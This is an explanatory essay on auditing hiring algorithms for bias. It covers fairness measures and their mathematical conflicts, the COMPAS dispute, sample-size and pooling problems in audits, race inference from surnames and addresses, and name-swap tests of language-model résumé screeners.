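Researchers disagree about how much the counterfactual definition adds to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that different causal models can fit the same data equally well but give different answers about whether a tool is fair.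 For any tool with equal selection rates, a critic can construct a model that explains the data and under which the tool is unfair. If Silva is right, no amount of data on a tool's results can establish counterfactual fairness by itself. The auditor also has to defend the causal model, and the provider's expert will probably prefer a different one.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The measures also differ in the data they need:

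| Measure | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Each applicant's group and result |
| Equal error rates | The same, plus whether each applicant was qualified, including those the tool rejected |
| Equal predictive value | The same, plus whether each advanced applicant was qualified |
| Counterfactual fairness | Each applicant's group and full record, plus a causal model |

The second row is usually the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the screener advances 90 of 200 applicants and the employer hires ten of them. A year later, supervisors' ratings of those ten give a rough idea of the tool's predictive value, although ten people are far too few to compare groups. The employer has no ratings for the 110 people the screener rejected, so it cannot calculate either error rate. A bank has the same problem because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

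An employer could find out how low scorers would perform by hiring a random sample of them, but it would have to accept some poor hires. It would also still rely on supervisors' ratings to measure performance. If supervisors underrate women, a screener that accurately predicts their ratings can have equal error rates and predictive values for men and women, as measured against those ratings, while rejecting women who would have done well.

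Missing information about race or sex also limits the use of measures other than the impact ratio. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that when demographic data are incomplete, auditors cannot directly apply group measures, or measures that count how many people's results would change if their group were different.

### Why a tool cannot satisfy them all

Even with perfect data, an auditor has to choose among measures of fairness, because a system generally cannot satisfy all of them at once. Chouldechova showed why with a short piece of algebra.

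Take a group of N applicants and let p be its **base rate**, the share who are qualified. The group then has pN qualified members. If FNR is the false negative rate, the screener advances pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Let PPV be the predictive value, the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. For every qualified person who advances, (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people also advance. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of unqualified people who advance, and dividing the result by the number of unqualified people in the group, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

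FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. Any difference in their false positive rates then comes from p/(1 − p), so the false positive rates must differ if the base rates do.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men but 30 of the women are qualified, perhaps because the employer advertised much more widely to women. The screener has a predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 for both groups. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.43 × 0.7 = 30% for men and 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.7 = 13% for women. The last column of the table shows the results if the screener had the same error rates for women as for men.

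| | Men | Women, equal predictive value | Women, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified and advanced | 35 | 21 | 21 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| Predictive value | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

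With equal predictive values, the screener fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, even though it identifies qualified men and women equally well. With equal error rates, it passes the rule, but only because it recommends 12 more unqualified women. For full demographic parity, it would have to recommend 50 women, of whom at most 30 could be qualified, so the predictive value for women could not exceed 60%.

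The conflict disappears in two main cases. One is when the base rates are equal, and the other is when the tool predicts perfectly, because both error rates are then zero. (For a yes/no tool, it is enough that no unqualified person ever advances and that the false negative rates match.) But a perfect tool can still fail demographic parity. It would advance 50 men and 30 women, for an impact ratio of 0.60.

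Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. A score cannot meet three conditions at once: calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the predicted trait, and the same average among people who do not. Again, the only exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to human decision makers, so replacing the screener with a recruiter would not remove the conflict.

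### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about criminal justice. COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether the police had arrested them again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives full counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, which are enough to calculate all of these rates. "Higher risk" means a score of 5 or more.

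| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied with the last row, which shows that defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both sets of figures were right. Under the formula, unequal error rates are unavoidable when the base rates are 51% and 39% and the predictive values are similar.

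Each measure suits a different person. Northpointe's measure helps a judge who wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend. ProPublica replied that defendants see things very differently, especially those whom the tool wrongly labels as future criminals. Chouldechova showed how to calculate the harm to them. If a higher-risk label adds a fixed penalty, Black defendants who do not reoffend receive a larger average penalty than white defendants who do not reoffend, and the gap equals the fixed penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a hypothetical penalty of 12 months, these Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average.

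Chouldechova calculated that removing this difference, by giving Black defendants the same false positive rate and predictive value as white defendants, would raise their false negative rate to about 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Different criminal histories do not fully explain the disparity. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

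Errors in the data can affect one fairness measure much more than another. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some reoffenders who were scored too late for a two-year follow-up. This inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake substantially changed the predictive values but hardly affected the error rates, which are calculated separately for people who reoffended and people who did not. An auditor who compares predictive values therefore has to be especially careful about who is in the sample.

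More fundamentally, the records show arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites national figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates are wrong, and so is every measure in the table that depends on knowing who reoffended.

### Does the score predict anything?

A bias audit can produce a perfect impact ratio for a tool that is useless for one group. Suppose that half of the 900 men and half of the 100 women who apply for a job are qualified. The screener advances half of each group, so its impact ratio is 1.00. It judges 80% of the men correctly but only 50% of the women, which is no better than chance. Its overall accuracy is still 77%, because only a tenth of the applicants are women. Neither a New York audit nor a provider's claim of 77% accuracy would reveal the problem.

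Detecting the problem requires validating the tool separately for each group. The four-fifths rule only compares selection rates, so it cannot settle whether the tool is legally justified or whether a less harmful alternative exists. An audit that includes validation can at least begin to address those questions.

Under the EEOC's text of the Uniform Guidelines, a validity study should include a search for other procedures, and other ways of using the same procedure, that have as little adverse impact as possible. For a résumé screener, this could mean comparing several versions of the model, or comparing a strict ranking with a simple cut-off.

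The Office of Legal Counsel rejects these rules, arguing that validation studies are costly, lead to more litigation over whether the study was good enough, and discourage employers from trying new hiring methods. It also disputes that the burden falls only on employers with a problem, since an employer often cannot know whether a procedure has adverse impact until it has tested for it. The National Women's Law Center considers this pressure a benefit because it has led employers to evaluate their selection criteria more rigorously.

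The cost is real, especially for a small employer. But the Office's presumption that selection procedures are job-related fits a typing test for typists, where the connection is obvious, better than a model with hundreds of variables. Burrows warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain, and in that case there is little basis for the presumption. Providers could spread the cost by running one study for many employers that have similar jobs and use the tool in the same way.

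### Should there be a pass mark?

A fixed numerical test, such as a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, would be much cheaper than a validity study. It needs only selection records, and anyone can compare the results of two tools. Cen and Alur point out that a standardised black-box test works on different algorithms and does not need rewriting when a provider changes how it trains the model.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue for clear criteria by analogy with financial auditing. They all have ties to BABL AI, a company that performs New York bias audits. They say an audit should end in a definite result, such as pass or fail, so that regulators and the public can act on it. The criteria should be public and precise enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each one. They warn that without common standards, the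 quality of audits will vary and auditors may become liable for false assurance.

These are good arguments for standardizing what auditors calculate and how, but weaker ones for a single pass mark, because a criterion can be clear without being a ratio. For example, an auditor can confirm or reject the claim that a provider tested its tool's predictive value separately for men and women.

The main danger of a pass mark is false reassurance. A threshold of 0.8 would pass the coin-toss screener and fail the flawless one. An employer can also improve the ratio without changing whom it hires, by lowering the cut-off and having the recruiter reject the extra applicants at the next stage. Defenders of a threshold can reply that a cheap test that catches some bad tools is better than an expensive one that nobody performs. This is convincing if a low ratio triggers a closer look and a high one is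 not treated as proof that the tool is fair, but not once a provider advertises that its tool has "passed".

The other objection is that a pass mark pushes employers to adjust results by group, as some technical remedies do. Hardt and colleagues, for example, equalize error rates by applying different cut-offs to different groups, which Title VII forbids in hiring. A US employer required to equalize error rates could therefore be legally barred from using the easiest way to do it. Hardt and colleagues would answer that the requirement also rewards employers for collecting information that predicts performance better for everyone, since more accurate tools can meet it more easily.

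The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer choosing between two equally accurate models could break the law by picking the one with the smaller racial disparity. Yet an employer that refuses such an alternative can lose a disparate impact case, and it can hardly look for a model with a smaller disparity without comparing results by race.

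## How much data does it take to detect bias, and how should it be grouped?

An employer that compares two models for racial disparity needs enough applicants to tell a real difference from chance. Even if a screener treats men and women alike, the 50 men and 50 women who apply in March will rarely have identical selection rates. Whether an auditor can rule out chance depends on the number of applicants and on how the auditor groups them.

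### How many applicants an audit needs

Suppose a screener's true selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, meaning the rates it would have over an unlimited number of similar applicants. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an auditor needs to detect such a gap. For two groups of equal size with selection rates p₁ and p₂, it simplifies to:

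people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which no gap exists. The 0.84 sets the test's **power**, its chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. With rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. With 50 per group, the same test would detect the gap only about one time in six.

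| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | about 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | about 1,560 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | about 3,210 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | about 6,740 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The last two rows show a bigger problem for auditors, because many employers interview only a small share of applicants. An employer that advances 5% of men and 4% of women has the same impact ratio as one that advances 50% and 40%, but an auditor needs data on more than 13,000 applicants to establish the disparity.

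Unequal group sizes also raise the total number of applicants needed. If only one applicant in ten is a woman, an auditor needs about 2,100 applicants to detect the gap in the first row, instead of 770. Adding more men soon stops helping, because even with an unlimited number of men the auditor would need about 190 women.

Measuring error rates takes more data than measuring selection rates, because only qualified applicants count towards a false negative rate. If 30% of women are qualified, an auditor needs data on nearly 1,300 women to find 385 qualified ones. In an example with a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues found that comparing true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

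All these figures are for a test in which the tool is presumed fair, so a small audit that finds no significant gap is only weak evidence of fairness. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing its own model might instead start by presuming the model is unfair.

### False alarms at the four-fifths line

The four-fifths rule takes no account of sample size. Suppose that 50 men and 50 women apply and the true selection rate is 50% for both. The chance that one group falls below the line anyway can be worked out in four steps:

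1. The standard error of each selection rate, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.07, or 14% of the rate.
2. The ratio of two such rates has a typical error of about √2 × 14% = 20%.
3. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, 0.8 is 0.22 below 1. That is 0.22 ÷ 0.20 = 1.1 standard errors.
4. A random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution falls that far below its average about 13% of the time. Either group could be the unlucky one, which doubles the chance to 26%.

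An exact calculation also gives 26%. With 500 people in each group, the chance drops below one in a thousand if the tool selects half of them, but is still about one in four if it selects 10%.

Testing more groups produces more false alarms, because the four-fifths rule compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, which is often highest only by chance. If four groups of 50 people have the same true selection rate, at least one group's observed rate falls below four-fifths of the highest about two-thirds of the time.

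A significance test takes sample size into account. The usual version divides the gap between two selection rates, s₁ and s₂, by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96.

In New York City's worked example, Black and Native American applicants both have selection rates of about 44%, against 52% for White applicants, so both groups pass the four-fifths rule. But a significance test gives a z of 2.6 for the 390 Black applicants and only 1.0 for the 41 Native American applicants. Chance alone could easily explain the gap for Native American applicants. It would produce a gap as large as the one for Black applicants less than 1% of the time, so a statistician would query that result even though it passes the four-fifths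 rule.

According to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), the legal system favours significance tests over the four-fifths rule, mainly because the tests are more consistent. The paper also criticises software toolkits that calculate the rule's ratio of selection rates and call it "disparate impact", as if the ratio alone decided the legal question.

Significance tests have the opposite weakness. With 100,000 people in each group, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49.5% is statistically significant, although few people would call a ratio of 0.99 a problem. It makes sense to count a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant, provided the auditor also reports large, significant gaps with ratios just above 0.8.

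### Many tests at once

At the 5% level, one test of a fair tool has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A full New York audit has about 20 ratios that could be low, though they are not independent because they overlap. A provider that tests 1,000 fair models once each should expect about 50 false alarms.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by limiting the share of false alarms among the flagged results. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the tool were fair. Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.003, 0.015, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.40. The auditor sorts them from smallest to largest and compares them, in order, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The second p-value is the last one within its limit, so the auditor flags the first two jobs. Without the correction, four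 of the five would count as significant.

The correction also discards some real disparities. It suits a researcher or regulator who wants to know how many jobs have a problem, but someone suing over one job has less reason to accept a stricter threshold because the provider has hundreds of other customers.

### How pooling hides bias

Combining jobs is the obvious way to get a larger sample, but it can make a disparity disappear:

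| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap in each is statistically significant (z = 2.8). The pooled ratio is 1 because the disparity against group B in job 1 cancels out the opposite disparity in the other job.

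Pooling data from two jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither. Suppose the screener for job 1 selects 60% of men and 60% of women, and the screener for job 2 selects 20% of each. If 160 men and 40 women apply for job 1, and 40 men and 160 women apply for job 2, the pooled selection rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. The ratio of these rates is 0.54, compared with 1 within each job.

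The Mantel–Haenszel test is a partial remedy. It compares people only with others who applied for the same job, then adds up the differences across jobs. It would correctly detect no disparity in the second example, but it would also detect none in the table, because group A's ten extra selections in job 1 offset its shortfall of ten in job 2. An auditor has to look at each job separately to find disparities that run in opposite directions.

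### One provider, 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling data had hidden disparities in a real hiring system. Its records come from pymetrics, a provider that screens applicants with online games, and cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

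Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its own database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. The company tried to remove bias from every model.

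Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate gives an impact ratio of 0.90, so every group passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had published the same conclusion earlier.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

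| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Most of the results for Hispanic applicants disappear after the correction, so many of them may have been due to chance. The results for Black applicants are much harder to explain that way. If each group were compared with one fixed group, at most about 2.5% of positions would be flagged by chance. The true false-alarm rate is somewhat higher because the comparison is always with the group that has the highest selection rate, but that can hardly explain the 17.6% of positions flagged for Black applicants.

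The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, describes these percentages as shares of applicants, but the paper's figures for people who applied to at least one such position are higher, at 30.7% and 18.5%. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

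Grouping the positions by broad occupation again hid most of this. The only ratios below 0.8 at that level were in architecture and engineering, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Combining race with sex reduced the number of positions with detected adverse impact but raised the share of applications they received. After correction, 56 positions showed adverse impact against Black women and 71 against Black men, compared with 82 against Black applicants as a whole. A drop is expected because disparities are harder to detect in smaller groups. But those positions received 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's, well above the 25.9% for race alone. One likely reason is that finer grouping produces a top group with a higher selection rate, which lowers every other group's ratio. Sex alone mattered little, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions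 and against men in one.

Race is unknown for about 60% of the applicants behind these figures. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore underestimate the problem, because they could not count affected applicants of unknown race or test positions with too few applicants of known race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but for any single position, including the applicants of unknown race could raise or lower the ratio, as in the New York audits.

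The researchers also had no data on job performance, so they cannot say whether the models picked good workers or whether pymetrics could have built equally good models with less disparity. A court would ask about both. Not all the positions are subject to American law, either. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. The data end in 2022 and come from one provider's games, so the percentages may not apply to today's résumé screeners.

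The lesson about pooling does not depend on those percentages. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, and New York's pooled example does not appear to separate results that way. But a position with 30 applicants is far too small to test by itself. Since about 23% of positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants, an auditor could reasonably start with the largest positions and state how many of the others were too small to judge.

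### People whom every model rejects

The same records showed a problem that comparing groups would not detect. Some people applied to several positions and were recommended for none of them. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions (more than 3,500 people) and 4% of those who applied to ten (only about 20 people, because few applied that often).

Some people will be rejected every time even if employers decide independently. If each of four positions rejected 42% of its applicants at random, 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all of them (0.42⁴). Bommasani and colleagues repeated this calculation more carefully, using the actual rejection rate of each position, and found that rejection from every position was more common than independent decisions would produce. They then applied the same method to an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications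 to 108 large American companies, which did not share one provider. The results of that experiment were close to what independent decisions would produce.

One possible explanation is that the models share inputs. An applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, and every model that assesses the applicant in that time uses them. In addition, 42 models were used for positions at more than one company, so a rejection at one automatically meant a rejection at the others.

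The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 models, and obtained usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person. But people do not apply to 495 jobs, and when the simulation limited applicants to positions whose applicant pools overlapped, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

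Some of these people may have been poor candidates for the jobs they applied for, and without performance data nobody can tell how many. Either way, discrimination law would help them only if their rejections were linked to a protected characteristic.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

An auditor cannot group applicants by race if nobody has recorded it. New York's guidance forbids inferring it, and an employer in the EU would need the permission in Article 4a, or another exception, to process inferred ethnic origin. American law generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages, so regulators estimated it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in a $98 million case against the car lender Ally, years before the bureau abandoned disparate impact.

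The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the method, called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of about 150,000 names, which gives the racial make-up of the people who have it. For Smith, 73% are White.
2. Match the address to a small census area.
3. Find the share of each racial group's national population that lives in that area.
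4. For each group, multiply the surname percentage by that share.
5. Divide each product by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

To keep the example to two groups, suppose the other 27% of Smiths are Black. An applicant named Smith lives in an area that is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's White adults and 10 in 100,000 of its Black adults (invented figures). Multiplying each group's share of Smiths by its figure for the area gives 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 for White and 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 for Black. The probability that the applicant is Black is 2.7 ÷ (0.73 + 2.7), or 79%.

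The auditor can use the 79% directly, adding 0.79 to the count of Black applicants and 0.21 to the count of White applicants. Or the auditor can set a threshold and assign everyone above it to a group. With a threshold of 80%, this applicant would not count as Black.

The CFPB checked the method on about 217,000 mortgage applications in which people had stated their race. It first excluded 12% of the records, nearly all because the surname was not on the list. When a Black applicant and an applicant of another race were picked at random from the rest, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black 95% of the time. For Native American and multiracial applicants, the estimates were little better than guesses. Classifying applicants by an 80% probability threshold undercounted Hispanic applicants by 25%, which is one reason the bureau used the probabilities themselves.

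The method assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live in the same neighbourhood. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes an improvement proposed by Greengard and Gelman, who use voter files to see which surnames occur in which places.

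### When inferred race distorts the gap

Even a fairly accurate method can mislead an audit. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) applies a version that also uses first names to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where voters state their race. It assigned each voter to the most probable group and labelled 81% correctly. But it labelled 32% of Black voters as White, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were White.

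Mixing the groups in this way makes them look more alike. Suppose a tool selects 40% of White and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, and that labelling errors are unrelated to who gets selected. With North Carolina's rates of confusion between these two groups, the auditor would measure selection rates of 38.9% and 32.3%. The measured ratio would be 0.83, so the tool would appear to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails.

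In practice the errors are often related to the outcome, because an address also indicates income. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains the effect with two imaginary neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor who goes by address assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poor one to group B.

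If 70% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B are rich, a bank that approves every rich applicant and no poor ones has true approval rates of 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assumes that rich applicants belong to A and poor ones to B counts all the approved members of B as A and all the rejected members of A as B, and so measures approval rates of 100% and 0%.

The first two rows below use the lending policies from the paper, and the third is an added example. The last column shows what happens if the auditor uses probabilities instead of labels.

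| How the bank treats people with the same income | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves B 10 points more often | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approves B 10 points less often | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Labels exaggerate the gap in all three cases. Probabilities give the right answer only in the first, where race makes no difference once the neighbourhood is known. They understate the gap in the third, where the bank disadvantages B among people with the same income, which is what an auditor would most want to detect. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real mortgage data. Labels generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that varied greatly with the threshold, and probabilities tended to understate it.

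Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance prices. When drivers were grouped by the race they had stated as voters, Black drivers' premiums were on average $2.66 a month higher than White drivers'. Mixing alone would have shrunk the measured gap to $1.71, but using inferred race increased it to $3.42. The premiums varied only by postcode, age and sex, so errors linked to location had an unusually large influence. An auditor of a résumé screener that ignores addresses might see more shrinkage and less exaggeration.

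An auditor with only inferred race usually cannot tell which effect is larger. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that a disparity generally cannot be determined from such information alone, however many applicants there are. Later work therefore calculates the range of disparities that fit the data, much like the bounds for missing data in New York. A wide range is at least a reason to collect better data. Xin and colleagues suggest a trusted third party that holds people's stated race and can link it to a company's decisions without revealing it to the company.

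## What can an auditor learn without seeing inside the system?

An auditor who knows applicants' race still cannot test for bias without observing the screener's decisions. A journalist may see only how an employer replies to applications, while an auditor hired by the provider may get the software, records of past decisions or both. Each kind of access supports different claims about bias.

| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
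|---|---|---|
| Public outputs only | Whether an employer responds differently to matched applicants | Whether the software or a recruiter caused the difference |
| Black-box queries | Whether changing part of an application changes the software's output | How real applicants fared |
| Decision records | Real applicants' selection rates by group | Why the rates differ |
| The model itself | What inside the model drives an output | How the employer uses the output |
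| Documents and staff | What the developers intended, tested and knew | What the finished model does |

Few auditors have all of these, although EU authorities come close under the AI Act. Whatever access auditors have, their findings apply only to the version of the system they examined.

### Two applications that differ only in a name

The oldest way to test for discrimination needs no cooperation from the organisation being tested. In the late 1960s, British researchers sent matched pairs of actors to look for homes and jobs, and compared how landlords and employers treated them. In 1977, the US housing department, HUD, began the first national audit of racial discrimination in home sales and rentals.

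No two actors match in everything an employer might notice, and actors who know the purpose of the study may behave in ways that produce the expected result. Actors are also expensive, so a study can include only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can distort the findings.

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) avoided these problems by using paper applications. The researchers sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively White names and the other half distinctively Black names. Résumés with White names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black names about one for every 15. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

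An outsider could run the same experiment on an employer that uses a résumé screener. A gap in callbacks would show that the hiring process responds to names, but the cause could be the software or the recruiter who reads the applications it passes.

### Language models as screeners

With black-box access, an auditor can submit both versions of a résumé directly to the software thousands of times. Some employers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read résumés, and many recent tests of this kind examine these models.

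Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real American job postings, they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

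OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap in advancement rates is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √1,396, or about 37. The difference was 510, nearly 14 times the standard error, so chance cannot explain it.

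Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names over White names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct older biases may have caused the reversal, but their experiment does not test this.

An average gap can hide how often a name changes a model's answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of those differences cancelled out. A model could change many decisions in both directions and still have a gap of zero. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise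 and criticism varied, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions unstable without consistently harming one group, a problem that an ordinary fairness audit might miss.

The result also depends on what the auditor asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All five models they tested estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Gao and colleagues' finding that most newer models favour women concerns interview decisions rather than salary estimates, so the two results need not conflict. The versions also differed in how they described the candidate, and a man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect an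 effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

### From the laboratory to an employer's product

A provider that builds a résumé screener on a language model adds its own instructions, and the employer may add details about the company and the job. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that these additions can create a bias that simpler tests do not detect.

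The researchers first used short prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, and found gaps close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also asked for candidates in the top 10%. (That last test used an older version of Claude 4 Sonnet.) Across all the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates and women.

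A laboratory result, whether it shows bias or not, is weak evidence about a particular employer's screener. Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt, invented candidates and one-word answers. Karvonen and Marks came closer to real hiring, but their prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. A gap between groups in the underlying model's results is a good reason to test the product. To do that, the auditor needs to query it with the employer's instructions, settings and cut-off.

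### When no difference means little

Even a test of the right product can miss a bias if it signals group membership too weakly. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people in Chicago about the names they planned to use. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive these names as Black, even though birth records showed that they were distinctively Black.

Language models can also fail to recognise a signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group that a résumé was meant to suggest. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for White ones. Otherwise, they mostly answered that they could not tell.

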